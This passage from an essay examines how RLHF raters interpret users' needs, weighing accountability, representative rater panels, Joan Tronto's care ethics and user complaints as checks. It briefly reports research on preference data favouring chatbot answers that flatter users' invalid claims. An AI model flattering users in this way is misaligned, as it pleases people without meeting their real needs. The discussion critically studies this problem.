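Coyne extends this argument to helpfulness, where it is weaker. OpenAI can decide that ChatGPT won't write false sick notes, but owning ChatGPT has no bearing on whether the weekend-work user wanted a script. Coyne also points out that "helpfulness" covers several qualities, including correctness and length, and recommends separate rating processes for qualities that need different models. A developer might set the tone itself, ask pharmacists about doses, and consult a representative panel about political subjects. Coyne acknowledges that somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

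Accountability is a better argument for extension. If raters merely apply the developer's judgement, the developer is clearly to blame when an answer does harm. Coyne worries that the other two models spread responsibility, since a developer can say that it trusted the experts or respected the vote. But a developer that uses raters as witnesses is still responsible for choosing to rely on them, just as a hospital that hires an incompetent surgeon is still to blame if it defers to the surgeon's opinion. Accountability also does little for users who don't know that anybody interpreted their request.

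### Whether a hired pool can represent anyone

The authority model would give raters the strongest claim, a right to decide, but its conditions are the hardest to meet. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority. A group might have some if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions.

Commercial raters rarely meet either condition. They apply for the work, pass a test that the developer or its contractor sets, and can lose the job if their ratings look wrong. Jurors, by contrast, hear both sides, discuss the case together, and stay on the jury whatever they decide.

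Coyne replies that powerful bodies sometimes create independent ones, as when a government sets up an agency to supervise it. A developer could do the same. A good test of the panel's independence would be whether the developer follows a result it dislikes. The panel is only advisory if the developer can quietly discard its ratings and commission new ones.

Even a perfect panel would lack users' authorisation. Coyne admits that nobody except the developer consents to raters' authority, and justifies that authority by random selection instead. This argument has some force for general rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, and a language model applies them to particular answers. Users can at least read and dispute those principles. The argument is much weaker for deciding what a particular stranger needs, because being typical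 of the public gives a panel no special knowledge of that stranger and no right to overrule them.

### Checking with the person who received the help

Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that grew out of feminist work in the 1980s, starts from the fact that everyone sometimes depends on other people's help. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the recipient responds. For Tronto, only the last phase can show whether the help met the need. Raters' judgements are almost never tested this way. Tronto's idea of care includes work that isn't intimate, such as mending a broken object or tuning a piano.

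The problem with raters is similar to that of a volunteer who brings a hot meal to a woman who has trouble moving. Feeding her would be quicker, and the volunteer has other people to visit, but she may prefer to feed herself. The volunteer is right that she needs to eat, but could still get her needs badly wrong.

Tronto also warns that in bureaucracies, the people who decide how to meet needs are often far from those who give and receive care. In RLHF, a developer takes responsibility, a rater interprets the need, a chatbot produces the answer, and a user receives it. The rater normally doesn't find out what happens afterward.

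Imagining oneself in the user's position doesn't make up for this. Tronto compares it to a game of "musical moral chairs", in which people take somebody else's seat but may miss things that matter about that person's situation. OpenAI's rule for borderline cases, which told raters to ask what they would rather receive, carries the same risk. Tronto recommends considering other people's positions as they express them. Borrowing Fraser's idea that interpreting needs is political, Tronto adds that those who receive care must take part in the interpretation. *The Capacity to Care* (2026) describes how Tronto later made this a fifth phase, "caring with", in which givers and receivers decide together what care to provide and how.

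The test can be too strict. In *Degrees of Care*, Bennett (2023) argues against philosophers who hold that an act counts as care only if the recipient recognises it as care. A patient in a coma can recover from pneumonia without knowing that anybody treated it. Recipients who want to spare a helper's feelings can also pretend that the help worked. Bennett thinks care comes in degrees, and that Tronto's account allows for this. Tronto later accepted that other people may judge the result when the recipient can't respond.

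That exception doesn't cover most chatbot users, who can type. But Bennett's broader point applies to them, because an answer may please users without serving them well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections of human preferences and measured how often people chose the answer that agreed more with the user. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site LMArena chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Paid participants in Meta's five-country project chose the less agreeable answer 2 points more often. The collections contained different conversations and answers, so this doesn't prove that paid raters resist flattery better. It does show why a user's immediate reaction isn't enough to determine what they needed.

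### Complaining, rephrasing and leaving

Developers could fairly object that users often tell a chatbot when it has misread them. Someone who wanted support and got a script can write "that's not what I meant", ask again or switch to a competitor. This is an advantage over many kinds of care, where the recipient, like the woman with the hot meal, can't get another helper within seconds.

Relying on users to complain works well for mistakes they notice. Somebody who asked for 200 words and got 400 will probably complain. But a job applicant whose letter didn't mention their driving licence can't complain about the omission if neither they nor the chatbot noticed it.

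Rephrasing also puts the work on the user, and some people do it better than others. A confident writer can explain exactly what was wrong with an answer, but someone who is frightened, exhausted or writing in a second language may accept the first reply. Tronto makes a similar point about people with few resources, who may be satisfied with very little because they don't expect more. A lack of complaints from such users is poor evidence that the chatbot has met their needs.

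Developers learn even less when users leave. They can see that somebody stopped using the chatbot, but not whether the answer was useless or so good that the person had no further questions. If 4% of users depend on a work visa, all of them could leave without much effect on the company's figures.

The main weakness of the reply is that a correction helps the user only in that conversation unless it reaches the people and models that judged the answer. A user may get a better message on the second attempt while the reward model keeps scoring the first one highly. Developers do train on some user reactions, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the rater misread the request, the guidelines were wrong or the chatbot made an ordinary mistake.

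A developer could get closer to Tronto's test by asking a few willing users what they had wanted, showing them the rater's summary, and asking a week or two later whether the answer had helped. This would cost more than a thumbs-up button and require clear consent. The developer would also need to read the replies carefully, since a user whose boss has stopped giving them weekend work may credit the chatbot's message when the real reason is that the busy season ended.
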